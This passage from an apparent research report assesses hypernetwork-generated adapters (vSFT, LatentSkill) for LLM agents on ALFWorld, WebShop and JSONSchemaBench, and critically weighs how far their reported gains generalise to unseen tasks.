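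Because the hypernetwork had trained on ALFWorld and the base model used with Reflexion had not, a fairer comparison is ordinary fine-tuning followed by Reflexion, which vSFT still beats by almost ten points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 84.0% with a single attempt, well above vSFT's first attempt, but only 85.8% with nine, so vSFT's advantage lies in learning from failures. Training vSFT took 54 hours, including data collection, compared with 623 for GRPO.

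On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a suitable product in a simulated online shop, vSFT succeeded on 49.0% of tasks and Reflexion on 30.8%. Using the larger model Qwen-Plus as supervisor only during the test raised vSFT's success rate to 50.4%. When Qwen-Plus also wrote the feedback for the hypernetwork's training data, the rate rose to 59.8%. Better feedback thus seems to help more during training than during the test, though it may also have produced more successful attempts to train on.

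The adapters also change how the model performs on unrelated tasks. Loading one generated from ALFWorld's general prompt and examples lowered the model's average score on unrelated tasks with long texts from 44.3 to 38.6. Scores for retrieving a stored value fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while those for multiple-choice questions rose from 17.8 to 64.3. An operator can avoid these effects by removing the adapter after the task.

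### What "unseen" means

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses "unseen" to describe rooms, so the 92.5% on the unseen set does not show that feedback can teach an agent new kinds of task. The 3,553 training tasks are of six types: placing an object, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it. Both test sets contain the same six types.

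The 140 tasks in the seen set take place in rooms from the training set and combine familiar objects and destinations, but the objects may be in different positions or look different. The 134 tasks in the unseen set take place in new rooms with new layouts. An agent trained on ALFWorld has therefore practised heating things in many kitchens before it has to heat something in an unfamiliar one. In this report's terms, these are new examples of familiar tasks.

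### Tests with other tasks

The researchers also tested whether feedback on some tasks can help with others. They merged the adapters from all successful tasks in one test set into a single adapter, then gave the agent one attempt at each task in the other set. It did substantially better than vSFT's usual first attempt. When they had Qwen-Plus summarise the feedback as a list of skills and kept that list in the prompt, the agent barely improved.

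This is good evidence that a correction can help beyond the task that prompted it. But the merged ALFWorld adapter weighted all six task types equally, so every type in the other set had contributed feedback. The same test on WebShop also used only shopping tasks.

JSONSchemaBench, which tests whether a model's output follows a specified data format, was further from the hypernetwork's training. After agent training on ALFWorld alone, the hypernetwork made Qwen3-4B follow the formats more reliably than instructions in the prompt did, especially the harder formats. It also beat the original document-trained hypernetwork, so learning to turn household instructions into behaviour had improved its handling of a very different kind of instruction.

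This supports only a fairly narrow claim. A format specification states exactly what the output must look like, whereas an instruction to write a title leaves most of that open. The scores measure whether the output fits the format, and an output can fit without containing the right information. The test also includes no failed attempts or feedback, so it does not show that vSFT can correct errors on a new kind of task.

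*LatentSkill* tests an unfamiliar task more directly, though its texts describe skills, not corrections. Its hypernetwork, which converts skill texts into adapter weights, was trained on about 171,000 skill documents, then on successful attempts at ALFWorld and at answering questions with a search engine. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B solved 74.3% of the seen set and 69.4% of the unseen set with skills as adapter weights, compared with 52.9% and 56.0% with the same skills in the prompt. On WebShop, which was not in the agent training, the model scored 23.9 out of 100 with an adapter, 10.3 without any skill and 6.7 with the skill in the prompt.

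An adapter generated from text can therefore help with a kind of task even if the hypernetwork never saw a successful attempt at it. But 23.9 is a low score, and the prompting baseline was weak. In the vSFT experiments, a model half the size scored 40.7 on WebShop with an ordinary prompt. The adapter's strength must also be set carefully, since multiplying it by 1.2 cut success on ALFWorld's unseen set to 8.2%, below the 47.0% the model achieved with no adapter.
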